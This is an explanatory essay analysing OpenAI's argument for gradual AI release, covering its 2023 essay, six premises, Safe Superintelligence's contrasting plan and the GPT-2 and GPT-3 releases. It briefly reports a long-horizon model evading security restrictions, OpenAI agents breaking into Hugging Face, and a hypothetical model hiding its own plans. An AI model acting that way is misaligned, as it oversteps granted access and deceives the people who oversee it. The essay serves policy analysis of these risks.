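# OpenAI's case for releasing AI gradually so that society can adapt

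## OpenAI and the statement of February 2023

OpenAI is an American company that develops artificial intelligence and makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Its leaders hold that the safest way to reach very powerful AI is to gradually release increasingly capable systems, so that people, governments and safety researchers can get used to each one and learn from it before the next arrives. The main text for this view is OpenAI's essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, published on 24 February 2023. Altman used AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans.

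### The company before the essay

Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. OpenAI (2015) announced that its funders had committed $1 billion and that it would not need to earn a financial return. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI declared that its primary duty was to humanity and promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. The computing power for large models cost far more than a nonprofit could easily raise, so in March 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control (OpenAI, 2019). Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their money, and any further returns would belong to the nonprofit.

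The company then employed about 100 people and planned to work only on new technology, with no commercial products. Four years later it had one of the most popular products in the world. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. A million people had used it within five days, and the bank UBS estimated that 100 million were using it by January (Hypergrid Business, 2023). In the launch announcement, OpenAI (2022) presented the chatbot as the latest step in its "iterative deployment" of AI systems. Its staff had designed ChatGPT's safeguards using lessons from two earlier releases, the language model GPT-3 and the programming model Codex, and they asked users to report bad answers to help improve the next system.

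By February 2023 the technology was also inside Microsoft's search engine, and TechSpot reported that the new Bing Chat had called some of its users liars. Altman wrote on Twitter that he expected people to adapt quickly to a world full of AI tools, because the benefits and the fun were too great to pass up, but that institutions would need longer. He thought regulation would be critical and would take time to work out. Fortune (2023) also quoted his remark that current tools were not very scary but that "potentially scary ones" might not be far off. He wanted people to have time to understand what was happening and society to have time to "co-evolve" with the tools, a word the essay used again five days later.

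In the essay's acknowledgements, Altman thanks people who read drafts, including Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, who both work on keeping advanced AI under control; Jack Clark, a co-founder of the rival company Anthropic; and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft.

### The terms

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Its 2023 essay defines AGI more loosely, as systems generally smarter than humans. One could in principle test a system against the Charter's definition by using a list of jobs, but the later definition comes with no such test.

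Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever described it as much more capable than AGI. They thought AI systems could conceivably, within ten years, exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations.

Alignment means getting an AI system to act as its developers and users intend. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes a failure of alignment as behaviour out of line with the relevant human values, instructions, goals or intent. Misuse is a separate problem, because a system that does what a criminal asks is following its user's intent.

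Training produces a model by adjusting its internal numbers, over a huge quantity of examples, until its outputs improve. Deployment is putting the model to use, whether among the developer's own staff or the public, and it can come long after training. OpenAI made ChatGPT by further training a model from its GPT-3.5 series, which it had finished training in early 2022, most of a year before the public could use the chatbot. A developer can therefore have a capable system that hardly anyone outside knows about, and when to release it is a separate decision from when to build it.

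"Timelines" means how long it will take until AGI exists, and "takeoff speed" means how quickly AI then goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. An estimate of one doesn't determine the other. One person might expect AGI in 2060 with superintelligence a month later, while another might expect AGI in 2028 followed by twenty years of steady improvement.

### Principles

Altman began by saying that AGI might bring material abundance, a faster-growing economy, new scientific knowledge, and help with almost any mental task for anyone who wanted it. He then warned of misuse, drastic accidents, and disruption of society. But because the possible benefits were so large, OpenAI believed it was neither possible nor desirable for society to stop AGI's development forever, so society and the developers had to "figure out how to get it right".

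Altman then stated the principles OpenAI cared about most. AGI should empower humanity, though he did not expect an unqualified utopia. People should share widely and fairly in its benefits, access and governance. The last principle concerns massive risks, and the case for gradual release starts there. He wrote that what seems right in theory often turns out stranger in practice. OpenAI therefore had to keep learning, he argued, by deploying less powerful versions of the technology to minimize the situations in which humanity gets only one attempt.

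### Three tasks for the short term

OpenAI's first task was to release successively more powerful systems and gain experience of running them in the real world, because it believed a gradual transition to a world with AGI was better than a sudden one. Altman expected powerful AI to make the world change faster, and he thought people would cope better if this happened in increments. Gradual change would let them see what was happening, experience the good and bad effects, adapt the economy and pass regulation. It would also let them decide together what they wanted from AI "while the stakes are relatively low".

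Altman also argued for gradual release on the grounds that most expert forecasts about AI had been wrong, and that the right decisions about bias, job losses and what AI systems should be allowed to do would depend on the path the technology took. This made planning in a vacuum very difficult, so he preferred a tight loop of releasing, learning and correcting. He also thought wider use of AI would mostly do good. OpenAI wanted to promote such use, for instance by offering an API (a service that lets other companies' software send requests to OpenAI's models) and publishing some models openly. In his view, wide access would lead to more and better research, spread power and bring in ideas from more people.

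In the same passage, OpenAI said it was becoming more cautious as its systems came closer to AGI, and that it would act as if the risks were existential, meaning that they could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. Altman wrote that the company "would significantly change" its plans for continuous deployment if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted. His examples of harms were help to malicious actors, social and economic disruption, and the acceleration of an unsafe race. He gave no threshold for this shift.

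The second task was to make models more aligned and easier for users to steer. Altman's example was the step from the first version of GPT-3 to InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, and then to ChatGPT. He wanted the world's institutions to eventually agree on very wide bounds for the use of AI, within which individuals would have a lot of freedom. The products would start out quite constrained, but users would be able to change the settings easily.

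OpenAI expected to need new alignment techniques for stronger models, and tests to show when existing techniques were failing. At first, it planned to have AI help people judge the work of more complex models and keep watch over complicated systems. Later, AI would also help researchers find new alignment techniques. Altman rejected a sharp division between safety and capabilities work because, he wrote, OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. But he added that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress needed to increase.

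The third task was a global conversation about how to govern AI systems and how to share their benefits and access to them fairly. Altman described this task in a single sentence and proposed no answers.

### Structure and promises

Altman next gave three reasons to expect OpenAI to act on all this even when it might cost money. The first was the Charter's clause on assisting other projects. OpenAI gave as a typical trigger a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. The second was the cap on investors' returns, which OpenAI had set at 100 times the investment for the first round and expected to lower for later ones. Altman said the cap removed the incentive to pursue unlimited profit and so risk deploying something catastrophic. The third was the nonprofit, which could override the for-profit side and even cancel the company's equity obligations to shareholders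 if safety required it. The nonprofit could also pay for a very large experiment in universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone.

That part of the essay no longer describes the company, and a notice at the top of the page has said so since 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the business is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company legally required to advance its stated mission and to consider interests besides those of its shareholders. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it and appoints its board. Returns are no longer capped, and all shareholders hold ordinary stock that rises in value with the company. At the time of the change, the Foundation held a 26 percent stake worth about $130 billion.

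Altman then proposed outside checks, some more firmly than others. OpenAI thought it important that "efforts like ours" submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and he said the company would return to the subject later in 2023. He said that at some point it might be important to get independent review before starting to train a system, and for the most advanced developers to agree to limit how fast they increase the computing power behind new models. He also wanted public standards for when to stop a training run, when a model is safe to release, and when to withdraw a model already in use. He thought major governments should have insight into training runs above a certain size. Several of these measures apply to training, before any release.

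### The long-term view

In the last part of the statement, Altman described the first AGI as one point on a continuum of intelligence. He thought progress would probably continue beyond it, possibly at the pace of the preceding decade for a long time. If it did, the world could become extremely different and the risks could be extraordinary. His examples were a misaligned superintelligence that does grievous harm to the world and an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence. Because so much was at stake, OpenAI called for great scrutiny of everyone trying to build AGI and for public consultation on major decisions.

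Altman considered AI that speeds up science a special case, perhaps with more impact than everything else. An AGI that could accelerate its own development might bring major changes surprisingly quickly, and he expected the final stages of the transition to go fast even if it began slowly. OpenAI thought a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe, so developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down "at critical junctures". Even if solving the technical problem of alignment did not require slowing down, Altman thought society might still need the time to adapt. He called the transition to superintelligence perhaps the most important project in human history, and wrote that success was far from guaranteed.

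### Later statements

OpenAI has returned to the subject many times since. These are the main later texts, in order of date.

- 22 May 2023: in *Governance of superintelligence*, OpenAI proposed coordination among the leading developers, possibly with a yearly limit on the growth of AI capability, and an international inspection body on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency.
- March 2025: in *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI based iterative deployment on the view that AI advances in a continuous series of systems, with no single AGI moment.
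- 6 November 2025: in OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), the company called for shared safety standards among leading developers and for a field of protective work comparable to cybersecurity, and it left open whether all developers should slow down as AI comes closer to improving itself.
- 26 April 2026: Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, described iterative deployment as a long-held strategy that OpenAI had discovered through its nervousness in 2019 about releasing the language model GPT-2.
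- 20 July 2026: in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company reported that a model built to work alone for long periods had evaded security restrictions during limited internal use, and that staff had paused access, added safeguards and then restored it, which OpenAI took as support for iterative deployment.
- 30 November 2026: in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

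## The argument for gradual release, premise by premise

Altman gave parts of his case for gradual release in the February 2023 essay, in interviews that year and in his testimony to the US Senate in May, but he never wrote it out as a formal argument. Put in order, the parts amount to six premises.

1. Someone will build AGI, and stopping its development forever is neither possible nor desirable.
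2. Theory predicts the risks of AI badly, so knowledge of them has to come from use.
3. AI capability grows in steps small enough for lessons from one system to carry over to the next.
4. People and institutions adapt to AI by experiencing it, and they adapt fast enough.
5. Society can survive and correct the mistakes that developers make now.
6. The developer will hold back when the balance of benefit and harm shifts.

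The conclusion is that a developer should release successively more powerful systems instead of waiting and releasing one very powerful system.

### The premises in Altman's words

In the essay, OpenAI denied that it was "possible or desirable for society to stop [AGI's] development forever". Whether it is possible depends on governments, companies and the supply of computer chips, while whether it is desirable depends on how much risk a person would accept for a chance at the abundance Altman described. The word "forever" makes this premise easy to accept, since even someone who wanted a ten-year halt could agree with it.

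According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI declared in November 2026 that it "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control, and it asked other leading developers to make the same commitment. This is compatible with OpenAI's earlier view, since superintelligence lies well beyond AGI. But the commitment means little unless all the leading developers can stop at some point, and if they can stop then, it's harder to insist that they couldn't have stopped earlier. OpenAI could reply that rivals will find it easier to agree once the danger is closer.

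The second premise is that developers have to learn some things about AI from experience rather than theory. Altman told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2023 that the only way he knew to solve a problem like alignment was "iterating our way through it", because so many predictions about AI had turned out wrong (The Singju Post, *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*). But in the same conversation he marvelled at how well OpenAI could predict a model's level of ability before fully training it, so he seems to have meant only that theory doesn't predict what people will do with a model or explain why it gives one answer and not another.

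Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, gave a narrower version. He wrote that OpenAI "can't anticipate every beneficial use, potential abuse, or failure", largely because the systems follow their users' instructions. A few hundred testers won't think of everything that millions of users will type. This reason applies less well to a system that works alone for days, where a failure may come from the model itself rather than from a request.

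People can also use a system before it is released to the public. At the Senate hearing, the psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of current AI methods, asked for independent scientists to examine systems before wide release, in something like a clinical trial. Altman's argument therefore depends on the public finding things such testers would miss. He told Fridman that the outside world's collective intelligence "helps us discover things we cannot imagine", and gave political bias as an example. He wasn't proud of ChatGPT's bias at launch, but he thought GPT-4, the more capable model OpenAI released in March 2023, was much better, as did many of the critics.

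The essay supports the third premise by saying that the first AGI will be "just a point along the continuum of intelligence", and Altman described progress to Fridman as a "continual exponential". An exponential curve is smooth, but its steps keep getting bigger. If capability doubles with every release, the step from the ninth system to the tenth is 256 times as large as the step from the first to the second, although the ratio between neighbours is always two. Whether lessons carry over depends on whether the ratio or the absolute size of the step matters for safety, and nobody has a unit of capability that would settle that question.

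OpenAI's main alignment method in 2023 was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare two of a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Altman told Fridman that this worked at the current scale, but that he did not think anyone had found a way to align "a super powerful system". So he was counting on OpenAI to learn enough from each model to find the next method in time, rather than on the same method continuing to work.

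Progress that is gradual inside a lab can still seem sudden to the public, which encountered several years of it in one week when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Altman said ChatGPT was important because it was easy to use, not because of its underlying model, which OpenAI had finished training months before.

The fourth premise is that people adapt to what they experience. The essay promised everyone "time to understand what's happening". When Senator Josh Hawley asked about AI and elections, Altman answered that people "are able to adapt quite quickly", according to the official hearing record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). He gave the example of Photoshop, saying that doctored images fooled people for a while before they learned that any picture might be doctored. He expected AI to be like that "but on steroids".

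Photoshop is a reasonable example of individuals adapting, but it doesn't show that legislatures can. Senator Richard Durbin observed at the hearing that the founders had designed the Senate to slow things down. Altman himself worried that users would check a model's answers less as the models got better, which would be adaptation in the wrong direction. He also told Fridman that we wouldn't know if language models were steering most of the discussion on Twitter, and people can't adapt to something they haven't noticed.

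Altman put the fifth premise most plainly to Fridman: "We want to make our mistakes while the stakes are low." When the journalist Kara Swisher asked him on New York magazine's *On With Kara Swisher* (2023) why the stakes weren't already high, he replied that "relatively is the key word". The premise claims both that society can survive early mistakes and that it can undo them, which are separate claims because a survivable mistake may still be permanent. OpenAI can change or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it has much less control over what other people build after seeing the model. Marcus gave the example of Auto-GPT, open-source software that gives AI systems access to the internet and to source code, which he said outsiders had built within weeks as a result of OpenAI releasing plugins for ChatGPT. OpenAI could withdraw the plugins, but it couldn't recall Auto-GPT's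 published code.

This premise is also about the present, so someone has to check it again with every release. In September 2026, Altman said that "it has all gone quite well so far", according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026). He added that the challenge gets harder as models become more capable, though the tools for meeting it improve too. The good record is some evidence that earlier mistakes were survivable, but weaker evidence that the next one will be, because people could also see a run of survivable mistakes just before one they couldn't survive.

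The sixth premise is a promise Altman made in his written testimony that OpenAI would be "increasingly cautious with the creation and deployment" of more capable models. At the hearing, Senator Chris Coons asked him how OpenAI decides that a model is safe enough to release. Altman said a model had to meet "a bar of safety" and that OpenAI had spent well over six months on GPT-4 after training it, partly on deciding what the standards would be.

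The promise also binds only one company. In a March 2023 ABC News interview, Altman warned that other developers would leave out some of OpenAI's safety limits (Mollman, 2023). OpenAI later stated the rule for everyone. *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI* (Das, 2025) reports that the company wrote that no one should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to "robustly align and control them". A year later, OpenAI complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) adds that OpenAI said its own pause in training that September had a "real competitive cost". If the argument is meant to show that the world will be safe, and not only that OpenAI is behaving well, the sixth premise has to cover every developer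 near the frontier.

### Facts, values and promises

Four of the six premises are claims of fact, one mixes fact with a value judgement, and one is a promise, so evidence bears on them in different ways.

| Premise | Kind of claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stopping AGI forever is neither possible nor desirable | Fact (possible) and value judgement (desirable) | A lasting halt that every capable country keeps and can verify would refute "not possible". No observation alone refutes "not desirable". |
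| 2. Knowledge of risks has to come from use | Fact | Researchers correctly predict the serious harms before release, or public use turns up little that private testing missed. |
| 3. Steps are small enough for lessons to carry over | Fact | A new system has a dangerous ability with no trace in the previous one, or safeguards that worked on one system fail on the next without warning. |
| 4. People and institutions adapt fast enough | Fact | Harm from a given level of capability keeps rising after years of familiarity, or laws keep arriving after the systems they were meant for are obsolete. |
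| 5. Present mistakes are survivable and correctable | Fact, true or false at a given date | Serious harm continues after the developer has withdrawn the model and fixed the fault. |
| 6. The developer will hold back | Promise | The developer releases a system that its own tests show to be too dangerous. |

The promise is hard to test because Altman gave no threshold. If OpenAI releases every model it builds, outsiders would have trouble telling whether the balance never shifted or the company ignored the shift. The fifth premise is even harder to test, because its clearest refutation would be an irreversible catastrophe, and nobody could use that evidence. In practice, people have to judge it from smaller failures and near misses.

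The argument also depends on a value judgement that Altman didn't list: that what everyone gains from learning from mistakes in public makes it acceptable for some people to be harmed by those mistakes. Many of these people never agreed to take part, and some don't use the product at all. Altman came closest to addressing this when he wrote to the Senate that everyone affected "should have a significant say in how AI develops further", but using a chatbot or complaining about one gives people fairly little say.

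### Three benefits

Altman claimed three benefits for gradual release, and each could be real even if the others were not. First, the developer learns about safety by seeing how its systems fail and how people misuse them. Second, society has time to adjust. Third, many people get access to AI, which he expected to spread both its benefits and the power that comes with it.

Safety knowledge depends on the premises about learning from use (2) and small steps (3), and on the promise to hold back (6), because a lesson doesn't help if the developer ignores it. Time for society depends on adaptation (4) and small steps, since the habits people form around one system have to suit the next. It doesn't depend on learning from use, because schools and courts would still need years to change even if researchers could predict every risk before release.

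The case for access depends on much less than the cases for the other two benefits. It must be good for many people to have these tools, and the release must actually give them the tools. Like the other two benefits, access requires present mistakes to be survivable (5), but it doesn't depend on the premises about learning, small steps or adaptation.

Access to AI can benefit users without helping OpenAI make AI safer. Altman's Senate testimony describes Ben Whittle, a pool installer with dyslexia who used a tool built on OpenAI's technology to write emails to his clients, and who believed it had helped him win a $260,000 contract. If dangerous misalignment appears only in systems far more capable than the one he used, and OpenAI learned nothing from his emails about preventing it, then his use of the tool had no safety benefit, even if it helped him win the contract. Millions of satisfied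 customers are good evidence that access helps people, but hardly any evidence that OpenAI is learning to control a superintelligence.

OpenAI could also learn a great deal about safety without wide access, by lending a model to five hundred outside researchers and releasing it to nobody else. It is less clear whether society could get its time to adjust without wide access. Governments could publish demonstrations and test results, but Altman told the Senate that people had joined the debate about AI more effectively because they had used it themselves.

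The benefits can also conflict. Access is widest when a developer publishes a model's weights, the internal numbers set by training, so that anyone can run a copy. Altman testified that OpenAI does not share the weights of its most powerful models outside the company and its partner Microsoft. Running the models itself helps OpenAI with safety, because it can watch for misuse and correct faults. But OpenAI also decides who may use the models and for what, so this kind of access spreads the usefulness of AI much more widely than it spreads power over AI.

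By November 2026 OpenAI was relying on competition to provide part of this third benefit. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, Altman and Brockman said their "core belief" was that AI should "maximize human empowerment", and argued that competition among developers helps to prevent power from concentrating in a single organisation. The first is a value judgement and the second is a factual claim about markets, and neither concerns whether OpenAI learns to make its models safe.

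### Two developers, five models

Altman often defended gradual release by describing the alternative. Good Morning America reported that he told ABC News there would have been a lot more downside if OpenAI had built "GPT-7" in secret and "dropped it on the world all at once". In The Atlantic's *Inside the Revolution at OpenAI* (2023), he imagined the company working in its building for "five more years" and emerging with something jaw-dropping that the public had had no chance to prepare for.

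A simpler version has two developers, Steady and Sudden, that build the same five models, one a year, each more capable than the last. Their staffs are equally good and run the same private tests. Steady releases each model when it is finished, and Sudden releases only the fifth.

On the day before the fifth release, Steady's engineers have years of records showing what users tried and which safeguards failed. Teachers have redesigned their exams, a few courts have heard cases, and legislators have used the earlier models and perhaps regulated them. Criminals have also had years to practise with the models, and rivals have learned what is possible and what sells. In Sudden's world, only Sudden's staff know what is coming, and they know only what their own tests have found. But Sudden's first four models have harmed no one outside the company.

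Steady's world looks better prepared, but how much better depends on the premises. If premise 2 is false and private testing finds the important dangers, Sudden's engineers know about as much as Steady's. If premise 4 is false and people don't adapt, years of exposure have done little to prepare Steady's world. If premise 5 is false and the third model does irreversible damage, Steady's world enters the fifth year worse off than Sudden's. If premise 6 is false and Steady would release the fifth model whatever it had learned, its records only help with repairs afterwards.

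The premise about small steps (3) matters most. If the first four models answer questions, but the fifth pursues its own plans for weeks and hides them, then Steady's records, the public's habits and the new laws are all based on a different kind of machine. Steady's world might even be in more danger than Sudden's, because four harmless releases will have made people less careful. If the fifth model is instead a somewhat better version of the fourth, nearly everything people in Steady's world have learned still applies.

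The set-up favours Altman in two ways. First, it gives both developers the same models on the same dates, although Steady's releases would bring in money and attract competitors, so its fifth model might well arrive sooner. Second, it offers only two choices. A third developer could give each model to independent scientists for a year, as Marcus wanted, publish what they found and only then sell it to the public. That developer would learn much of what Steady would about safety, and society would have some warning, though the public would get access later. Altman's comparison with a secret GPT-7 is a good argument against Sudden, but not for preferring Steady to this third developer.

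The comparison between Steady and Sudden also doesn't cover a developer that stops at the fourth model, because both build all five and disagree only about what to release. OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 would require developers to stop in some cases, since they would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before building a more powerful system.

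## What counts as iterative deployment

Iterative deployment, OpenAI's name for the practice it recommends, has four parts. The developer releases a system to people outside the company, observes what they do with it and how it fails, corrects the system or its safeguards, and uses those observations to decide whether, when and in what form to release the next system. Steady, the imaginary developer that releases each of its five models as soon as it is finished, would not be practicing iterative deployment if it collected five years of user complaints and changed nothing, because it would be releasing AI gradually without learning from the releases.

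OpenAI often describes the practice more loosely. In a comment to the US government on openly published models, OpenAI (2024) called it "gradually putting increasingly capable AI into people's hands" while helping society adjust. A company could do that on a fixed timetable and ignore what happened after each release. The fourth part is the hardest for outsiders to check, because a company that studies the evidence and finds it reassuring releases its models on the same dates as one that ignores it. A useful question is what finding would have made the developer delay or cancel the next release.

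### Similar practices

Iterative deployment covers a series of systems, while an ordinary beta test covers one nearly finished product that a software company has usually already decided to sell. The company gives the product to some of its users so that they can find faults before the general launch, and most of those faults annoy only the testers. In iterative deployment, the developer also has to look for harm to people who never used any of the systems, such as the readers of a fake news story.

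Staged release means opening one system to users in steps. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the time between steps is for monitoring malicious use and studying possible harms, and it generally lasts weeks or months, sometimes years. The developer can base each step on what was observed after the last one. But the developer has usually built the whole system before the first step, so these observations mostly affect who gets the system and when.

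What people learn from a staged release depends on who examines the model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey from Stanford University, recommended outside audits during staged releases, with a neutral board choosing who gets early access. When the developer chooses, auditors may fear losing their access if they report unflattering findings.

Publishing a model's weights weakens the correction step, because the developer can't recall copies people have downloaded. It can still learn from how people use them and build the next model differently. A leak can have the same effect on a developer that meant to go slowly. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later. As an example of the control a developer keeps by holding on to the weights, OpenAI told the US government that it and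 Microsoft had found and disrupted state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. With the weights, those hackers could have run the models on their own machines, and OpenAI would never have seen them.

Internal deployment, in which a developer's own staff use a model, gives the developer some chance to find and fix faults, as OpenAI did with its long-horizon model in 2026. But employees are an unusual group of users, and the public gets no chance to adapt.

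### Safe Superintelligence's plan

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left in 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which planned to build in private until its superintelligence was finished. In its founding statement, SSI called itself a "straight-shot" lab with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It intended to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and said that having no product cycles would protect the work from short-term commercial pressure.

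Sutskever explained the appeal of this to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. He said a company that sells AI has to take part in a "rat race" that forces it to make difficult trade-offs. This is a good argument against iterative deployment as companies practise it, because a developer that depends on revenue from its releases will find it hard to hold one back, while a lab with nothing to sell doesn't have that problem.

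But when Patel asked whether SSI still planned a straight shot, Sutskever answered "Maybe". He said the plan might change because superintelligence might take a long time, and because he saw a lot of value in people having the most powerful AI and being affected by it. Reading an essay about AI, he said, doesn't compare with seeing an AI do things, and he thought that even most people who work on AI can't imagine the future systems. He now placed more importance on "AI being deployed incrementally and in advance".

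Patel also argued that aeroplanes and Linux became much safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them, and he couldn't see why superhuman AI would be different. Sutskever replied that he would release even a straight-shot system gradually, and that the only question was "what is the first thing that you get out of the door". He imagined a first system like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little and learns each job by trial and error.

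That reply is a smaller concession than it seems, because a gradual release that starts with a superintelligence is a staged release of one extremely powerful system. The developer could observe the system and correct mistakes, but only once the stakes were high. Altman's reason for starting early was to make the mistakes before then.

In SSI and NVIDIA's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence Inc. and NVIDIA Announce Long-Term Strategic Partnership* (2026), SSI still described itself as a straight-shot lab. After getting "rare access" to SSI's closely guarded research, the chipmaker NVIDIA was investing in the company and letting it use enough hardware to increase its computing power about tenfold. So at least one outsider had examined the work, though it was also a supplier and an investor. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported that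 some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for a product, and that one of them, Gavin Baker, had said a first language model was days away. Sutskever said nothing. If the report about the investors is right, SSI is less insulated from commercial pressure than it hoped to be.

### GPT-2 in four steps

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model it had trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-2 could write a page or more of coherent prose, though it often took a few tries. It also made errors, such as sometimes describing fires burning under water.

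In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would publish only a much smaller version of GPT-2. It worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but wanted to limit how many would do so at first and give the field time to discuss what such systems might do.

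In May, OpenAI called the approach "staged release" and said people should be able to "evaluate the impacts of release after each stage". Each new version was two to three times the size of the one before. The last came out on 5 November, according to the technology site Synced (2019).

| Step in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The full model could help people produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. |
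| May | 355 million | This version was riskier than the first but much less risky than the full model, and many others could already train something similar. |
| August | 774 million | Readers found GPT-2's articles almost as credible as real ones, and software could not detect them reliably. |
| November | 1.5 billion | There was no strong evidence of misuse, and the full model was only slightly more convincing than the August version. |

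(OpenAI first gave the two smallest sizes as 117 and 345 million.)

Much of the evidence came from outside researchers whom OpenAI had given access to the larger versions. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University had a person pick out GPT-2's better articles, as a propagandist would, and found that 72 percent of one group of readers judged them credible, compared with 83 percent for articles from the New York Times. In the same August update, OpenAI estimated that a useful detector would need to be right at least 99.9 percent of the time, while existing methods reached the low to mid-90s.

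By November the Cornell team had credibility scores out of ten for three sizes of the model: 6.07 for the May version, 6.72 for the August version and 6.91 for the full model. The last increase was small, which made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had also shown that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing but found no case of anyone doing so, and it acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat.

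The 2019 release clearly includes the first two parts of the definition, release and observation. It arguably includes the fourth, because OpenAI said in advance what might stop it. In August, OpenAI planned to publish the full model within a few months, but said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change this. There is less sign that the evidence changed what OpenAI did. OpenAI reported that the Cornell survey had made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models", but it did so in the same post that released a larger one. By November, other developers had published bigger models, and OpenAI continued with its plan partly to give the field a "test case" of a complete staged release.

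Correction was the weakest part. OpenAI published a detector and a description of the model's known biases, but it couldn't change the copies people had already downloaded. All four sizes of the model also existed by May. OpenAI made its main correction in 2020, by releasing its next model differently.

### The GPT-3 API

In June 2020 OpenAI (2020) gave outside developers access to its next language model, GPT-3, through an API, which kept the model on OpenAI's own computers. OpenAI said it chose this over publishing the weights because the API would bring in money for research, let small companies use a model that was too expensive for them to run, and let OpenAI respond to misuse. The last reason drew on GPT-2, for which malicious use had been a main concern and would be hard to prevent once anybody could download the model.

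The API began as a private beta for approved customers. Before an application could go live, OpenAI reviewed how open-ended it was, who would use it and how its makers planned to handle misuse. OpenAI could cut off customers whose products caused harm, such as harassment, spam or radicalisation. It also suggested ways to make riskier applications safer, such as limiting the length of outputs or having a person check them. As it gained experience, it expected to permit more kinds of use and to draw finer distinctions among the worrying ones. The arrangement had all four parts of iterative deployment, and a correction to the model or the rules could reach every user at once. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that misuse of the API had often taken different forms from those the company had feared most. A developer that can change its rules after release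 can respond to unexpected misuse much better than one that has to predict it beforehand.

Withholding model weights made research harder for outsiders. OpenAI later acknowledged that published weights make it easier for academics to study how models work inside. Researchers had to apply for access to GPT-3, and OpenAI's academic programme, which started with very few people, had tens of thousands of applicants.

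At the New York Times's DealBook Summit in November 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the team had debated whether to keep its systems away from any contact with reality until they were completely finished, according to the news site Infobae, which reported his words in Spanish. He called that the most frightening world possible and said he wouldn't have wanted to be responsible for switching on such a system without trying more controlled versions first. He and Altman were defending the company at the summit over its agents' break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face.

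The 2020 announcement, which Brockman co-wrote, supports part of this. OpenAI said that seeing what went wrong in real use would help it deploy future systems safely. But it gave money as its first reason both for selling a product and for not publishing the weights, and it didn't discuss building in secret. The team may well have debated that privately. Brockman's comparison, like Altman's with a secret GPT-7, leaves out the option of giving only outside researchers access to the model.

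### Was GPT-2 the opposite of iterative deployment?

In March 2025, OpenAI gave a new account of GPT-2 in *How we think about safety and alignment*. OpenAI wrote that it had once expected AGI to arrive at a single moment, when AI systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, the only way to practise for the moment was to treat weak systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as OpenAI had done with GPT-2 in 2019. It said it had since rejected that view and had adopted iterative deployment because it had come to see progress as continuous.

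Brundage, who later led policy research at OpenAI and has since left, objected publicly to the new account (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He said the GPT-2 release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and had foreshadowed it, since OpenAI released the model in stages and shared lessons at each one. "None of it", he said, had depended on expecting a sudden AGI. He also thought the new account shifted the burden of proof, so that anyone urging caution would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and without it the company would "just keep shipping". He called this a very dangerous attitude towards advanced AI.

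The 2019 documents support Brundage on why OpenAI held GPT-2 back. The February announcement raises concerns about spam, phishing and fake news, which were problems for the model OpenAI already had, and doesn't mention AGI or a sudden leap. OpenAI described GPT-2 as a "direct scale-up" of its predecessor and expected more data and computing power to bring further improvement. That sounds a lot like the continuous view of AI progress that OpenAI later said it had come to hold.

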